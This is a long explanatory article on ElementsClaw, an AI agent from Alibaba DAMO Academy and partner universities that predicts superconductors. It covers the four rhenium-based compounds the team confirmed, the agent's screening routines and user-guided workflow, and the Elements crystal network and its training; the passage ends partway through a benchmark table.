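# ElementsClaw, Alibaba DAMO Academy's AI agent for finding superconductors, and its four new compounds

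## The July 2026 announcement and the problem of finding superconductors

ElementsClaw is an artificial intelligence (AI) agent that searches for superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance and expel magnetic fields when cold enough. It combines a neural network for atoms and crystals with language models that read the scientific literature. DAMO Academy, the research institute of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, announced the agent on 3 July 2026 together with Renmin University of China and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The business news service Yicai (第一财经) relayed the post from DAMO's public account that morning in *阿里达摩院：AI智能体发现4种全新超导材料，已获实验验证* (2026). The agent had predicted 68,000 possible superconductors, and researchers had made four new ones and confirmed that they superconduct.

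All four compounds contain rhenium, a rare heavy metal, along with zirconium, hafnium or both. Two also contain some scandium or vanadium. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports each compound's critical temperature, below which it superconducts, in kelvin (K). The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, −273.15 °C. Even the compound with the highest critical temperature must be cooled to about −267 °C (6 K).

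| Compound | Critical temperature | Where the candidate came from |
|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | 6.5 K | A variation on a crystal that had already worked, with scandium in place of some zirconium |
| HfZrRe4 | 5.9 K | A crystal structure that the agent generated from scratch |
| Zr4VRe7 | 3.5 K | An existing database entry, for which the agent predicted a different structure |
| Hf21Re25 | 2.5 K | A compound already in a crystal database, but not on record there as a superconductor |

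Li and colleagues also made two close relatives of HfZrRe4 that superconduct at 5.9 K and 5.7 K, but neither the paper's abstract nor the press coverage includes them in the total of four.

The work was divided roughly by institution. Mingze Li and Songyou Li of Renmin University and Yu Rong of DAMO conceived the model and the agent, supervised by Wenbing Huang at Renmin's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence. Deli Zhao of DAMO supplied the computing resources. Lihong Wang made and measured the compounds at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under Shifeng Jin. Another author works at Tsinghua University. The people who made the predictions and those who tested them are co-authors, as is normal for this kind of work, so the four temperatures come from a single team.

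The team posted the paper in April 2026, before the announcement, as a preprint (a paper made public before journal publication). Two inconsistencies in the third version suggest that Zr3ScRe8, the compound with the highest temperature, was added late. The abstract gives a top temperature of 6.5 K, but the discussion section still describes candidates "reaching 6 K", and the list of starting materials for the laboratory work includes hafnium, zirconium, rhenium and vanadium but not scandium. The team also presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings. The abstract of that presentation, *ElementsClaw*, lists the same four compounds and headline figures as the paper.

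The July announcement added publicity and data. 凤凰网科技's *阿里达摩院：AI自主发现4种全新超导材料，已获实验验证* (2026), a same-day report from the Chinese portal Phoenix, said that DAMO had opened its database of predictions to researchers free of charge. Two weeks later, 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, a report for *China Science Daily*, specified that the database covers all 2.4 million stable crystals the agent had screened, not only the 68,000 promising ones. DAMO also described ElementsClaw as the industry's first AI agent for discovering superconductors, a label that Chang (2026), in *Can Alibaba’s AI transform superconducting materials discovery?*, attributed to the company.

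### What a superconductor does

Ordinary metals have electrical resistance because the electrons that carry a current collide with impurities and vibrating atoms, losing energy as heat. In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury with liquid helium and found that its resistance vanished at about 4.2 K. As far as anyone has been able to measure, the resistance of a superconductor is zero, and a current in a closed superconducting ring can circulate for years with no power supply.

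Physicists discovered the other defining property of superconductors in 1933. When a superconductor cools through its critical temperature in a magnetic field, currents form near its surface and cancel the field inside. A metal that only had zero resistance would keep whatever field was already inside it, so laboratories test a suspected superconductor magnetically as well as electrically. The magnetic test also helps show how much of a sample is superconducting, because the strength of the response depends on the superconducting volume. A resistance measurement can fall to zero even when most of the sample is not superconducting, because a thin thread of a superconducting impurity can carry the current from one end to the other.

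Critical temperatures vary widely. Pure hafnium superconducts only below 0.12 K. Other well-known values are 39 K for magnesium diboride, 92 K for a copper oxide called YBCO, and 200 K and 260 K for the hydrogen-rich compounds H3S and LaH10, which reach such temperatures only under pressures of more than a million atmospheres. Li and colleagues listed these values in their language model's instructions so that it would not mistake them for measurements of a new compound. Two thresholds matter in practice because they determine which coolant will work. Liquid nitrogen, which is cheap, boils at 77 K, while the more expensive liquid helium boils at 4.2 K. Zr3ScRe8 and HfZrRe4 superconduct a little above helium's boiling point, and the other two new compounds only below it.

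The largest established use of superconductors is in strong magnets, for hospital scanners and particle accelerators. According to Chang, better materials could also change power grids, quantum computing and magnetically levitated trains. A high critical temperature helps in all of these, but the material also has to tolerate strong magnetic fields and large currents, and manufacturers have to be able to make it into wire. That last step can take decades. Physicists have known about rare-earth barium copper oxides, the family that includes YBCO, since the late 1980s. Xinhua's *Chinese research report draws roadmap for development of high-temperature superconducting materials* (2026) describes a review of tapes made from these materials by the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which still listed ten key scientific and technological challenges in January 2026.

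### Two kinds of superconductor, one of them computable

Electrons repel each other, but in a superconductor they form pairs. Physicists have been able to explain why since 1957 for one large class of materials. The atoms in a metal crystal are positively charged because they have given up some of their electrons. A passing electron pulls the nearby atoms slightly towards itself. Atoms are heavy and slow to spring back, so the electron briefly leaves behind a region of extra positive charge, which attracts a second electron and loosely binds the two together. Below the critical temperature, the pairs settle into one shared quantum state, and an impurity can't deflect a single electron without enough energy to break a pair. Heat supplies that energy, which is why superconductivity disappears when the material warms up.

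Physicists call materials that work in this way conventional superconductors. The electron–phonon coupling, written λ, is a single number that measures how strongly the electrons interact with the crystal's vibrations (a phonon is a unit of vibration). Physicists can estimate the critical temperature from λ and the typical frequency of the vibrations. Both follow from the kinds of atoms in the crystal and their positions, so a computer can in principle work out a conventional superconductor's critical temperature before anyone has made the material.

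In unconventional superconductors, the vibrations of the crystal do not explain the electron pairing. The best-known are the cuprates, such as YBCO, which contain layers of copper and oxygen. Another family contains iron. Physicists have argued about the mechanism in the cuprates for four decades without agreeing, so there is no accepted method for computing their critical temperatures.

Press accounts of ElementsClaw tend to treat conventional superconductors and cuprates as the same problem. Chang attributes the slow pace of discovery to the lack of a complete theory that would predict superconductivity, and 赵 similarly writes that the physical mechanism remains unclear. This is a fair description of cuprates but much less so of conventional superconductors, for which the theory is in decent shape but takes a lot of computation to apply. ElementsClaw learned critical temperatures mainly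 from calculations on conventional superconductors, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that those calculations are inadequate for cuprates and iron-based superconductors. There is therefore little reason to expect the system, as built, to find another material like the cuprate YBCO.

### Why the calculation is slow

A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. A complete description needs only the unit cell, a small box of atoms that fills the crystal when copied side by side in every direction. The crystal structure consists of the shape of that box and the kind and position of each atom in it. A chemical formula gives only the proportions of the elements, not how the atoms are arranged.

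The arrangement of a compound's atoms can affect its critical temperature as much as the elements it contains. Li and colleagues collected known superconductors from the literature, including a compound of zirconium, ruthenium and phosphorus in equal parts that has a critical temperature of 11.6 K in one crystal structure and 3.7 K in another. Their collection also lists three structures of molybdenum nitride, with critical temperatures of 5, 12.1 and 13.8 K. Predicting a critical temperature from physics therefore has to start from the structure.

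Researchers usually calculate a material's properties from its structure with density functional theory (DFT), which uses quantum mechanics to compute the material's energy and electronic behaviour. An exact calculation is infeasible for any real crystal because each electron's motion depends on that of all the others. DFT instead works with the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in space, and puts the complicated part of the interaction between electrons into one approximate term. The approximation is good for most metals, but the usual versions of the term fail in cuprates because the electrons influence one another so strongly. This is the inadequacy that Li and colleagues concede.

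Calculating electron–phonon coupling takes far more work than a routine energy calculation for a small unit cell. For one candidate, Zr2VRe3, Li and colleagues first adjusted the atomic positions and the cell step by step until the force on every atom was almost zero. Then they computed how the crystal vibrates and how the electrons respond to each vibration, repeating this over a 4 × 4 × 4 grid of points to sample vibrations of different wavelengths and directions. Finally, they put the coupling strength, λ, and the vibration frequency into a formula to obtain a critical temperature.

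They write that standard DFT calculations for this compound take about two days. At that rate, a single machine would need about 13,000 years to process the 2.4 million crystals that ElementsClaw screened. Large computing centres can run many such calculations in parallel, and several groups have done so. But the two datasets of computed superconducting properties on which Li and colleagues trained their model are still small, with 8,241 structures in one and 1,227 in the other.

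Besides speed, another difficulty is that a computer can calculate a critical temperature for a crystal that nobody can make. If a mixture of other compounds of the same elements has a lower energy than the intended compound, the sample will tend to separate into that mixture. DFT can estimate these energies and so filter out many hopeless cases. It is less help with practical questions, such as whether the compound can be made at a temperature and pressure that an ordinary laboratory can reach. Hydrogen-rich superconductors, which need very high pressure, are an extreme example. Li and colleagues set such materials aside by assuming normal pressure when they judged whether a candidate was feasible.

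Even if a predicted compound can be made, it may not superconduct as expected, because the calculation assumes a perfect crystal, while real samples have defects, traces of other compounds and slightly wrong proportions of elements. The team made Zr2VRe3, for example, but the bulk of the sample did not superconduct.

### What the databases of known superconductors contain

Instead of computing everything from scratch, researchers can learn from superconductors already measured. The main collection is SuperCon, which Japan's National Institute for Materials Science maintains. Reports on ElementsClaw put its size at about 2,000 materials, compared with the agent's 68,000 candidates, but Li and colleagues themselves write that SuperCon holds more than 33,000 records of experimental critical temperatures.

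The two figures count different things. The 33,000 are records, each with a chemical formula and a temperature but no atomic positions. Many are near-duplicates, because researchers often vary a material's composition in small steps to see how the critical temperature changes, and each step can become a separate entry. The 2,000 are what the paper calls "ordered crystals", in which each site in the unit cell belongs to one particular element. In a disordered crystal, atoms of two elements may share the same kind of site at random, or some sites may be empty, so no single unit cell describes the material exactly. Many of the most studied superconductors, including the cuprates, are disordered. Leaving out repeated and disordered entries removes most of the database, and Chang's phrase "known superconducting materials" obscures this.

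The 68,000 candidates are 34 times as many as the ordered crystals but only about twice as many as the records. Neither ratio supports the paper's claim that the agent expanded "known superconducting space by orders of magnitude", because the crystals and records come from measurements, while the candidates are predictions that are nearly all still untested.

SuperCon3D is meant to supply the crystal structures missing from SuperCon. Its makers matched SuperCon's formulas with structures from the Materials Project, a large public database of DFT calculations, so that each entry has atomic positions as well as a measured critical temperature. Li and colleagues used only the ordered part of SuperCon3D. They kept the original SuperCon for secondary checks because, besides the missing structures, they found redundant data and labelling errors in it.

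SuperCon3D has large gaps of its own. When the team searched the literature for superconductors with a confirmed structure, they ended up with 158, and 66 of these were not in SuperCon3D. Some of the absentees are hardly obscure. They include niobium nitride, at 13.7 K, and the niobium–aluminium compound Nb3Al, at 18.5 K, both of which physicists have studied for decades. It would be wrong to read the 66 as forgotten discoveries. They are mostly cases where the critical temperature sat in one publication and the structure in another, and nobody had joined the two in this database. (The paper's discussion section describes them as missing from SuperCon, but the comparison that the team actually ran was with SuperCon3D.)

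### Where neural networks and language models come in

A reliable calculation takes days, the computed examples number in the thousands, and much of the experimental knowledge is scattered across papers. ElementsClaw uses one kind of software for the computational problem and another for the scattered knowledge.

A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called parameters, which training tunes until the program's outputs match a set of examples. If the examples are crystal structures with their DFT results, the network learns to approximate those results without solving the equations of quantum mechanics. Li and colleagues report that their networks assess Zr2VRe3 in less than two seconds, compared with two days for the DFT calculation. However, the network also learns DFT's errors, and it may be wrong about crystals unlike those in its training data.

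A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next small piece of a text. Such models can extract from a paper whether a compound superconducts, at what temperature and in which crystal structure. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run other software, called tools. Given a goal, it chooses a step, runs a tool and uses the result to choose the next step. ElementsClaw's tools include the networks that assess crystals.

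Li and colleagues justify this design with what they call the decision problem. Earlier AI systems could propose millions of crystals, far more than any laboratory can test. Someone has to choose which few to make, weighing each compound's predicted superconducting temperature against the chance that it is unstable, toxic, too hard to produce or already known.

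## How the agent plans its work, calls its tools and takes direction from people

ElementsClaw gives part of this weighing to a language model. Li and colleagues based the software around that model on OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under a different name. Steinberger designed it as a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer, connects to an outside language model such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and takes instructions through a chat app.

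### Tools, skills and the loop that connects them

*The Agent Loop and Skills*, an essay on OpenClaw's design, explains that the program's core is a loop that lets the language model run tools. The model only produces text, so to use a tool, it writes the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. OpenClaw then runs the matching code and adds the result to the conversation for the model to read. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another request.

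OpenClaw's *Overview* documentation page distinguishes tools from skills. A tool is a function that performs an action, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web. OpenClaw sends the model definitions of only the tools that the user's settings allow. A skill is a file of instructions, such as the sequence of commands for a recurring job, that OpenClaw loads into the model's prompt. It explains how to use the tools the model already has, without adding new abilities.

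The specialised tools in ElementsClaw are four versions of Elements, the team's neural network for atoms and crystals. Elements-T predicts a crystal's critical temperature, and Elements-C estimates how likely the crystal is to superconduct. Elements-E predicts whether a compound is stable, and Elements-G generates a crystal structure for a given formula. The agent also uses two open-source programming libraries. Pymatgen compares a candidate's energy with the energies of competing compounds, and matminer uses the properties of the elements in a chemical formula to turn it into a list of numbers that a program can sort or plot. A literature module fetches papers about a compound for a language model to read.

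The language model passes the atomic positions to Elements-T and gets back a critical temperature, which it would estimate badly on its own. But the language model still chooses which tool to run and on what input, and it interprets the result, so it can make mistakes at those steps.

*The Agent Loop and Skills* reports that OpenClaw still mostly worked when given a deliberately vague skill and a poorly described tool. That flexibility helps with open-ended questions but is less suitable for checks that must run the same way on thousands of crystals. ElementsClaw has two fixed routines for those checks.

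### The two routines

The first routine applies when the user supplies a crystal structure:

1. Elements-T predicts the critical temperature.
2. Elements-C gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that the material superconducts.
3. The agent calculates the formation energy, which is the compound's energy per atom relative to its pure elements. (The paper assigns this step to Elements-G, the structure generator, but must mean Elements-E.)
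4. If the predicted temperature is above 4 K and the confidence is above 0.5, the agent classifies the material as a "high-confidence superconductor".

When the user supplies only a chemical formula, the agent has to find a structure first:

1. Elements-G generates a crystal structure. This took about five minutes for Zr2VRe3, far longer than any other step.
2. Elements-E estimates the formation energy, which must be negative, meaning that the elements release energy when they form the compound.
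3. Using pymatgen, the agent works out the energy above hull: how far the compound's energy lies above that of the most stable mixture of competing phases with the same overall composition. The limit is 0.05 electronvolts per atom.
4. If the structure passes both stability tests, Elements-T and Elements-C assess it as in the first routine.

These rules are looser than the label "high-confidence" suggests. A confidence just above 0.5 means only that the classifier rates superconductivity as more likely than not. The routine for known structures also calculates the formation energy but does not use it in the decision. That is reasonable for a crystal that someone has already made or screened for stability, but the routine would also accept a crystal that could not exist.

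The 4 K threshold applies to the predicted temperature, which can differ greatly from the measured one. Elements-T predicted 6.9 K for Hf21Re25, but the team measured 2.5 K. Zr4VRe7 was also below the threshold, at 3.5 K. If the predictions had been accurate, the agent would have rejected two of the four superconductors that DAMO announced.

### Four stages, from 72,000 crystals to seven samples

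Li and colleagues organised the search into four stages, each of which feeds the next.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening and literature labelling | About 72,000 crystal structures from two databases | 1,524 structures with a predicted critical temperature above 4 K: 158 known superconductors, 385 known non-superconductors and 981 unverified cases |
| 2. Creation of a classifier | The 158 superconductors and 385 non-superconductors | Elements-C |
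| 3. Choice of chemical systems | The 981 unverified cases | Two combinations of elements: hafnium–zirconium–rhenium and zirconium–vanadium–rhenium |
| 4. Choice of compounds to make | Database entries and newly generated structures within those two combinations | Six compounds that the agent expected to superconduct, and one that it expected to be unstable |

One of the two databases in stage 1 is the Materials Platform for Data Science (MPDS), a large collection of crystal structures from published experiments. The other covers materials with a kagome lattice, a pattern of corner-sharing triangles. The kagome database's creators include an L. Wang and an S. Jin, presumably the Lihong Wang and Shifeng Jin who ran the laboratory side of the ElementsClaw project. If so, the human experts had influenced the search before the agent started, because the kagome database supplied Zr2VRe3, the compound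 that led to the zirconium–vanadium–rhenium system.

The agent first filtered the 72,000 structures with Elements-T. Only about 2% passed, which kept the amount of literature to read manageable. A language model then used published papers to label the remaining candidates.

In stage 4, the agent used its routine for known structures on Hf21Re25, an MPDS entry, and its routine for bare formulas on HfZrRe4 and its two close relatives. The seventh sample, HfZrRe, was a deliberate test of the stability filter. The agent had rejected it, and it separated into a mixture in the furnace, as predicted.

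The team found Zr3ScRe8 after the four stages, by running Elements-T and Elements-C on the full set of 2.4 million crystals.

### What "self-evolution" refers to

According to the paper, ElementsClaw is capable of "autonomous self-evolution", so it does more than call a fixed set of tools. The conference abstract, *ElementsClaw*, refers to "self-evolving workflows", and 赵 reported that the agent evolves by itself once it finds new leads in the literature.

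The paper uses stage 2 as its worked example. After stage 1, the agent had 543 materials that the literature had established as either superconducting or non-superconducting. The agent used them to fine-tune Elements, training the network further on this smaller dataset until it could distinguish the superconductors from the rest. This produced Elements-C, a new tool that both routines now depend on.

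Automating this step is sensible because Elements-T learned critical temperatures from calculations, while the labels from the literature record how real samples behaved. The new tool therefore adds evidence that the calculations lack. Li and colleagues have so far shown the approach working for superconductors, but they argue that it would work in other fields too. For example, a researcher could direct the agent to the literature on battery electrolytes or catalysts, have it compile a dataset, and get a specialised model for that field.

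The term "evolution" still overstates the process, because the language model that plans the work does not change. People also checked every compound that the language model had marked as a superconductor, so the labels were not purely the agent's own work.

The search learned from laboratory results through the researchers, who did not feed those results back into the models in the same way. When Zr2VRe3 failed, the team blamed magnetic vanadium atoms, which can break up electron pairs, and left the correction to future models. When the other compounds succeeded, the researchers told the agent to look for crystals that kept the same hexagonal framework and left the rhenium atoms in place. That instruction led to Zr3ScRe8.

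### How much the agent did on its own

The Chinese word 自主 ("autonomous" or "independent") featured prominently in the July coverage. Phoenix used it in its headline and said in its opening sentence that the agent had discovered the four materials autonomously and verified them by experiment. Two weeks later, 赵 wrote more carefully that scientists had used the agent to predict the candidates.

The paper's supplement includes the dialogue from stage 3, in which a user and the agent went from 981 unverified cases to three recommended compounds over five user prompts.

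The first told the agent to run Elements-C on the 981 cases. The classifier gave each one a raw score, called a logit, which converts to a probability by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of zero is a probability of 0.5. The agent found 314 candidates with scores above zero.

In the second prompt, the user asked for a map of the results and for promising three-element systems. The map was to be made with t-SNE, a method that compresses long lists of numbers into two dimensions so that similar items are close together. The agent computed a numerical fingerprint of each formula with matminer, drew the map and picked out a region in the lower right that was rich in high-scoring candidates. It then counted how often each element appeared in that region. Zirconium appeared most often, 37 times, followed by boron with 36 and silicon with 32, and the agent suggested investigating compounds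 that contain zirconium.

The user accepted zirconium and asked which partner element gave the highest average score. The agent answered rhenium, at 4.176, ahead of sulphur at 4.098, and called zirconium–rhenium the most promising direction. The evidence was thin, since the rhenium average came from two compounds and the sulphur figure from one. Converted to probabilities, the scores are 98.5% and 98.4%. Zirconium had occurred only once more than boron in the region the agent examined, and the agent had drawn that region's boundary on a map whose axes have no physical meaning. Rhenium alloys were still a defensible choice because several were already known to superconduct, but these numbers were not enough to rank them above the alternatives.

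The fourth prompt was the longest, and it reads like a checklist from someone who knows the databases well. It specified the filters in order, including the exact stability limits, and even which status an MPDS entry needed to have in a second database, the Materials Project. The agent applied them and reported how many candidates remained after each step:

| Filter | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Start | 314 |
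| Remove known superconductors and non-superconductors | 273 |
| Remove duplicates of the classifier's training data | 246 |
| Remove radioactive and toxic elements | 166 |
| Remove MPDS entries with mismatched formulas | 146 |
| Remove high-temperature and high-pressure phases | 139 |
| Remove purely theoretical or hard-to-make structures | 139 |
| Remove phases that the Materials Project lists as unstable or does not list | 53 |

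The first filter removed 41 known cases from a pool that was meant to exclude them. Four formulas among the final 53 (BW, NbRu, TaRu and TaBRu) also appear in the team's list of known superconductors. Their predicted temperatures are different there, so they are probably other crystal structures of the same compounds, but a chemist would want to know that before calling them new.

Finally, the user restricted the list to materials containing zirconium or rhenium, which left 14, and asked for the three with the highest confidence. The agent named Hf21Re25, Zr2VRe3 and Zr21Re25. The team made the first two, and one of them superconducted. They skipped Zr21Re25 because it is known to be difficult to make.

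The paper's main text describes this episode without mentioning that a user dictated the filters. It says ElementsClaw "implements a multi-step automated filtering pipeline" and prioritises rhenium-rich compounds of zirconium. The user's role is clearer in the supplement, which calls the process a "guided interaction".

The orchestration can still arguably be called autonomous. Li and colleagues describe the agent as "autonomously planning and executing actions in response to user instructions", and the dialogue largely supports this. In the second prompt, the user specified a plotting method and a goal. The agent chose the fingerprint, marked out the region, decided to count elements and identified zirconium without further instructions. A scientist without programming experience could have run this analysis by typing a few sentences.

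The search that found HfZrRe4 shows the agent's planning better than anything in stage 3. Once the hafnium–zirconium–rhenium system was settled, the agent worked through the possible proportions of the three elements in a 12-atom formula, 55 of which include all three. It generated crystal structures, discarded the unstable ones and ranked the rest by their predicted superconductivity. The team made the three compositions this process produced, and all three superconducted. The published dialogue covers only stage 3, so it is unclear how much prompting the search took.

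The agent is "autonomous" in the sense that it carries out tasks on its own, but people set those tasks and wrote the rules the language model used to judge papers.

People did all the laboratory work. The paper describes the agent checking whether published synthesis conditions are within the limits of ordinary equipment, a narrower role than 赵 gives it in writing that it can design experimental plans as a materials scientist would. When the first attempt at Hf21Re25 produced a mixture of two compounds, the researchers tried five different starting proportions until they found one that worked. Li and colleagues expect "increasingly autonomous discovery loops" in the future, when agents of this kind will be connected to robotic laboratories.

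## Elements, the model of atoms and crystals behind the tools

Elements, the network that Li and colleagues fine-tuned to make the agent's four specialised tools, has about a billion parameters. Only a few thousand crystals have computed superconducting properties, far too few to train a network that large from scratch. The team therefore pretrained Elements on 125 million structures, from which it learned general patterns in atoms and crystals without any information about which of them superconduct.

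### From a crystal to a graph

Elements takes its input as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each atom in the unit cell is a node labelled with its chemical element. An edge joins any two atoms within 12 ångströms (Å) of each other. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring atoms in a metal are about 3 Å apart. The edge stores the vector from one atom to the other, which gives the network both distance and direction.

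A crystal repeats indefinitely, so an atom near one face of the unit cell has neighbours in the next cell. The program searches for neighbours in the cell and the 26 copies around it, a 3 × 3 × 3 block. If an atom is at position x, its copies are at x + Lz, where L contains the three edges of the unit cell, called lattice vectors, and z is a set of three whole numbers, each −1, 0 or 1. Two atoms can have several graph edges between them, one for each copy within range.

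The settings also cap the number of neighbours at 20, which in a typical metal is a tighter limit than the 12 Å cutoff. Such a metal has about 0.05 atoms per cubic ångström, so more than 300 atoms lie within 12 Å of any given one. If the program keeps the nearest 20, as such programs usually do, those 20 all lie within about 4.6 Å. Information from further away has to travel from neighbour to neighbour through the layers of the network.

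A short reach makes it harder for the network to capture the shape of a large unit cell. Li and colleagues therefore give each atom three extra edges, called self-loops, connecting it to its own copies one cell away along each lattice vector. These edges store the lattice vectors, so each atom receives the cell's dimensions and angles directly. An earlier crystal network, Matformer, used six such edges per atom, and the team halved the number to speed up training. In their test, self-loops reduced the network's error in restoring distorted atomic positions and cells by about 11%.

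### Why rotation matters

Rotating a crystal leaves its energy unchanged, while the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Physicists call the energy invariant and the forces equivariant. For a rotation R applied to the atomic positions x, the two rules are:

E(Rx) = E(x) and F(Rx) = R F(x)

A network that takes in raw coordinates without these rules has to learn from examples that a rotated crystal is still the same crystal. Researchers can train it on rotated copies, but that takes computing time, and its predictions may still vary slightly with orientation. An equivariant network has the rules built into its arithmetic, so what it learns from one orientation applies to all. The critical temperature is invariant too, so a tool that predicts it benefits in the same way.

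To achieve this, the network sorts the numbers that describe each atom by how they change when the structure rotates. A degree-0 feature is a single number that rotation leaves unchanged. A degree-1 feature consists of three numbers that turn together like an arrow. A feature of degree l has 2l + 1 numbers, and higher degrees describe finer detail in the arrangement of the neighbours. Elements goes up to degree 4, where each feature has nine numbers. Some networks that need less computation reduce the geometry to distances and angles before passing anything between atoms, which discards directional information.

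### The EquiformerV2 backbone and what the team changed

The core of Elements is EquiformerV2, an existing network for atoms. It is a Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, which calculates how much weight each part of its input should give to the others. In EquiformerV2 the parts are atoms, and the network weights the messages each atom receives from its neighbours. *EquiformerV2* (2023) explains that its predecessor, Equiformer, kept the Transformer's general design but replaced the ordinary numbers with features of different degrees and the operations with equivariant versions.

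The computation those operations needed to combine features up to degree L grew as L⁶, which kept L low. EquiformerV2 first rotates the features so that each edge points along a fixed axis, which simplifies the calculation and reduces the growth to L³. *EquiformerV3* (2026), which introduces the network's successor, says this reduction made higher degrees practical.

In Elements, each atom starts with features that encode its chemical element and the distances and identities of its neighbours. Twelve layers then update these features. In each layer, every atom receives weighted messages from its neighbours, and a small network processes the result. Separate output modules, called heads, then turn the final features into predictions such as an energy or a force.

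Besides the self-loops, the team made two main changes to this design. One is the "long-range residual connection", where "long-range" refers to distance across the network's layers, not within the crystal. The last two layers add each atom's starting features back to their output, to keep information about the atom's element from being lost in a deep network. In a test with a 28-million-parameter version, this reduced the error in predicted energy by only 1.6%, from 21.97 to 21.61 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt). The paper's supplement calls this a "precipitous decline" in one place and, accurately, "marginal but consistent" in another.

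EquiformerV2's other change is in how it applies the nonlinear functions that every neural network needs between its linear steps. Applying such a function separately to the three components of an arrow would break equivariance, because the result would depend on the orientation of the coordinate axes. EquiformerV2 instead treats the features as a pattern on the surface of a sphere. It computes the pattern's value at a grid of points, applies the function to each value and converts the result back into features.

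Li and colleagues reduced the grid from the standard 18 × 18 (324 points) to 2 × 2 (four points). Memory use fell from 10.9 to 7.4 gigabytes, training time from 11.7 to 9.8 hours, and the energy error slightly, from 22.24 to 21.61 meV. They suggest that a coarse grid filters out fine-grained noise and so prevents overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning general rules.

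This saving probably sacrifices some of the symmetry that motivated the design. The team cites a rule of thumb that an exact conversion at degree 4 needs a grid of at least 10 × 10 points. Elements uses only four, and by the paper's formula they all lie in one plane. The model is therefore likely to be only approximately equivariant, so its predicted energy for a crystal may change slightly when the crystal rotates. The team could have measured this change by rotating some test crystals, but the paper reports no such check.

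### The 125 million training structures

The pretraining collection contains 125.21 million structures, of which 106.55 million are crystals and 18.66 million are molecules. Li and colleagues assembled it from public databases of DFT calculations, and it covers nearly every element that is not strongly radioactive.

| Source | Structures (millions) | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| OMat24 | 100.8 | Crystals away from equilibrium |
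| Transition1x | 9.6 | Molecules partway through chemical reactions |
| ANI-1x | 4.9 | Distorted small organic molecules |
| PCQM4Mv2 | 3.37 | Molecules at equilibrium |
| NOMAD | 3.3 | Crystals at equilibrium, from many research groups |
| Alexandria | 1.4 | Crystals at or near equilibrium |
| Transition1x, low-force part | 0.79 | Molecules with almost no net forces |
| GNoME | 0.5 | Crystals proposed by Google DeepMind's networks |
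| JARVIS-QETB | 0.45 | Crystals with almost no net forces |
| Materials Project force data | 0.2 | Crystals with almost no net forces |
| OQMD | 0.1 | Crystals at or near equilibrium |

(The rounded figures for equilibrium crystals add up to slightly more than the 5.75 million that the paper gives as their total.)

At equilibrium, the forces on every atom balance and the structure stays as it is. About 92% of the structures in the collection are away from equilibrium, and each is labeled with its energy and the force on every atom. From these, the network learns what happens when atoms are too close together or too far apart, which it could not learn from undisturbed crystals.

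OMat24, a dataset from Meta, supplies four-fifths of the data. Its distorted crystals come from simulations of atoms moving with heat, random displacements of atoms and cell edges, and the intermediate steps saved as a crystal settled into its resting shape. The molecular datasets cover more extreme situations. ANI-1x was built by training several networks and running new DFT calculations where the networks disagreed most. Transition1x follows about 10,000 organic reactions, including the high-energy arrangements in which bonds break and form.

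The equilibrium structures come without energies or forces. They also supplied the 2.4 million crystals that the agent later screened for superconductors. For Alexandria and OQMD, the team kept crystals with energies no more than 0.08 electronvolts per atom above the most stable competing mixture. For JARVIS-QETB and the Materials Project data, they required only that the average force on the atoms be below 20 meV per ångström. The paper calls all these structures "stable", but a crystal that passes only the force test may still tend to decompose into other compounds.

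### Two training tasks and one loss

For the equilibrium structures, the program shifts every atom by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 Å, and distorts a crystal's lattice vectors in the same way. The network must predict the shifts from the distorted structure alone. Subtracting them would return the atoms to their equilibrium positions, so the network learns what an equilibrium structure looks like without being given its energy.

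For the non-equilibrium structures, the program adds no noise, and the network predicts the total energy and the force on each atom. The network has separate energy heads for molecules and crystals because their energies differ so much in scale, but it uses one force head for both.

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a single number that combines all the errors:

L = L(positions) + L(cell) + 5 × [L(molecule energy) + L(crystal energy)] + 20 × L(forces)

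Each term is a mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of sign. Forces have the largest weight and carry the most information, since a structure with 50 atoms has one energy but 150 force components. However, the weights don't directly measure importance, because the terms have different units and typical sizes.

The force on an atom is the slope of the energy as the atom moves. The force head in Elements predicts forces separately, so they aren't guaranteed to match the slope of the predicted energy. Shoghi, Kolluru and colleagues (2023), in *From Molecules to Materials*, also predicted forces separately when pretraining JMP, a similar model developed at Meta, because calculating the slope requires an additional pass through the network. When they fine-tuned JMP to predict forces, they generally calculated them from the slope.

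Pretraining Elements took 286 hours (about 12 days) on 64 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 18,300 GPU hours. The network went through the collection twice, in batches of 4,096 structures. Shoghi and colleagues needed about 34,400 GPU hours for the larger version of JMP, but on the much slower V100 chip.

Either figure is small compared with the computation needed to produce the training data. Petersen, Tirsgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Atom-JEPA*, note that OMol25, another public collection with 150 million labelled structures, took about 6.6 billion CPU hours to calculate. Elements could learn from so many energies and forces because other organisations had already run the DFT calculations and published the results.

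### How Elements compares with other models

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Elements on 22 tasks and compared it with published results for other models. They describe it as state of the art on most of them. But they left out JMP, which had been public for two and a half years and had been tested on several of the same benchmarks. Its larger version, JMP-L, has 235 million parameters, about a quarter as many as Elements.

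Six of the tasks involve predicting a property. Two come from QM9, a set of about 134,000 small organic molecules, and concern the energies of the highest occupied electron orbital (HOMO) and the lowest unoccupied one (LUMO). The other four come from Matbench, a standard collection of tests for crystals. All the figures below are average errors except those in the last row, where a higher score is better.

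| Task | Elements | Best rival in the team's comparison | JMP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOMO energy (meV) | 10 | 13.4 (GotenNet) | 8.8 |
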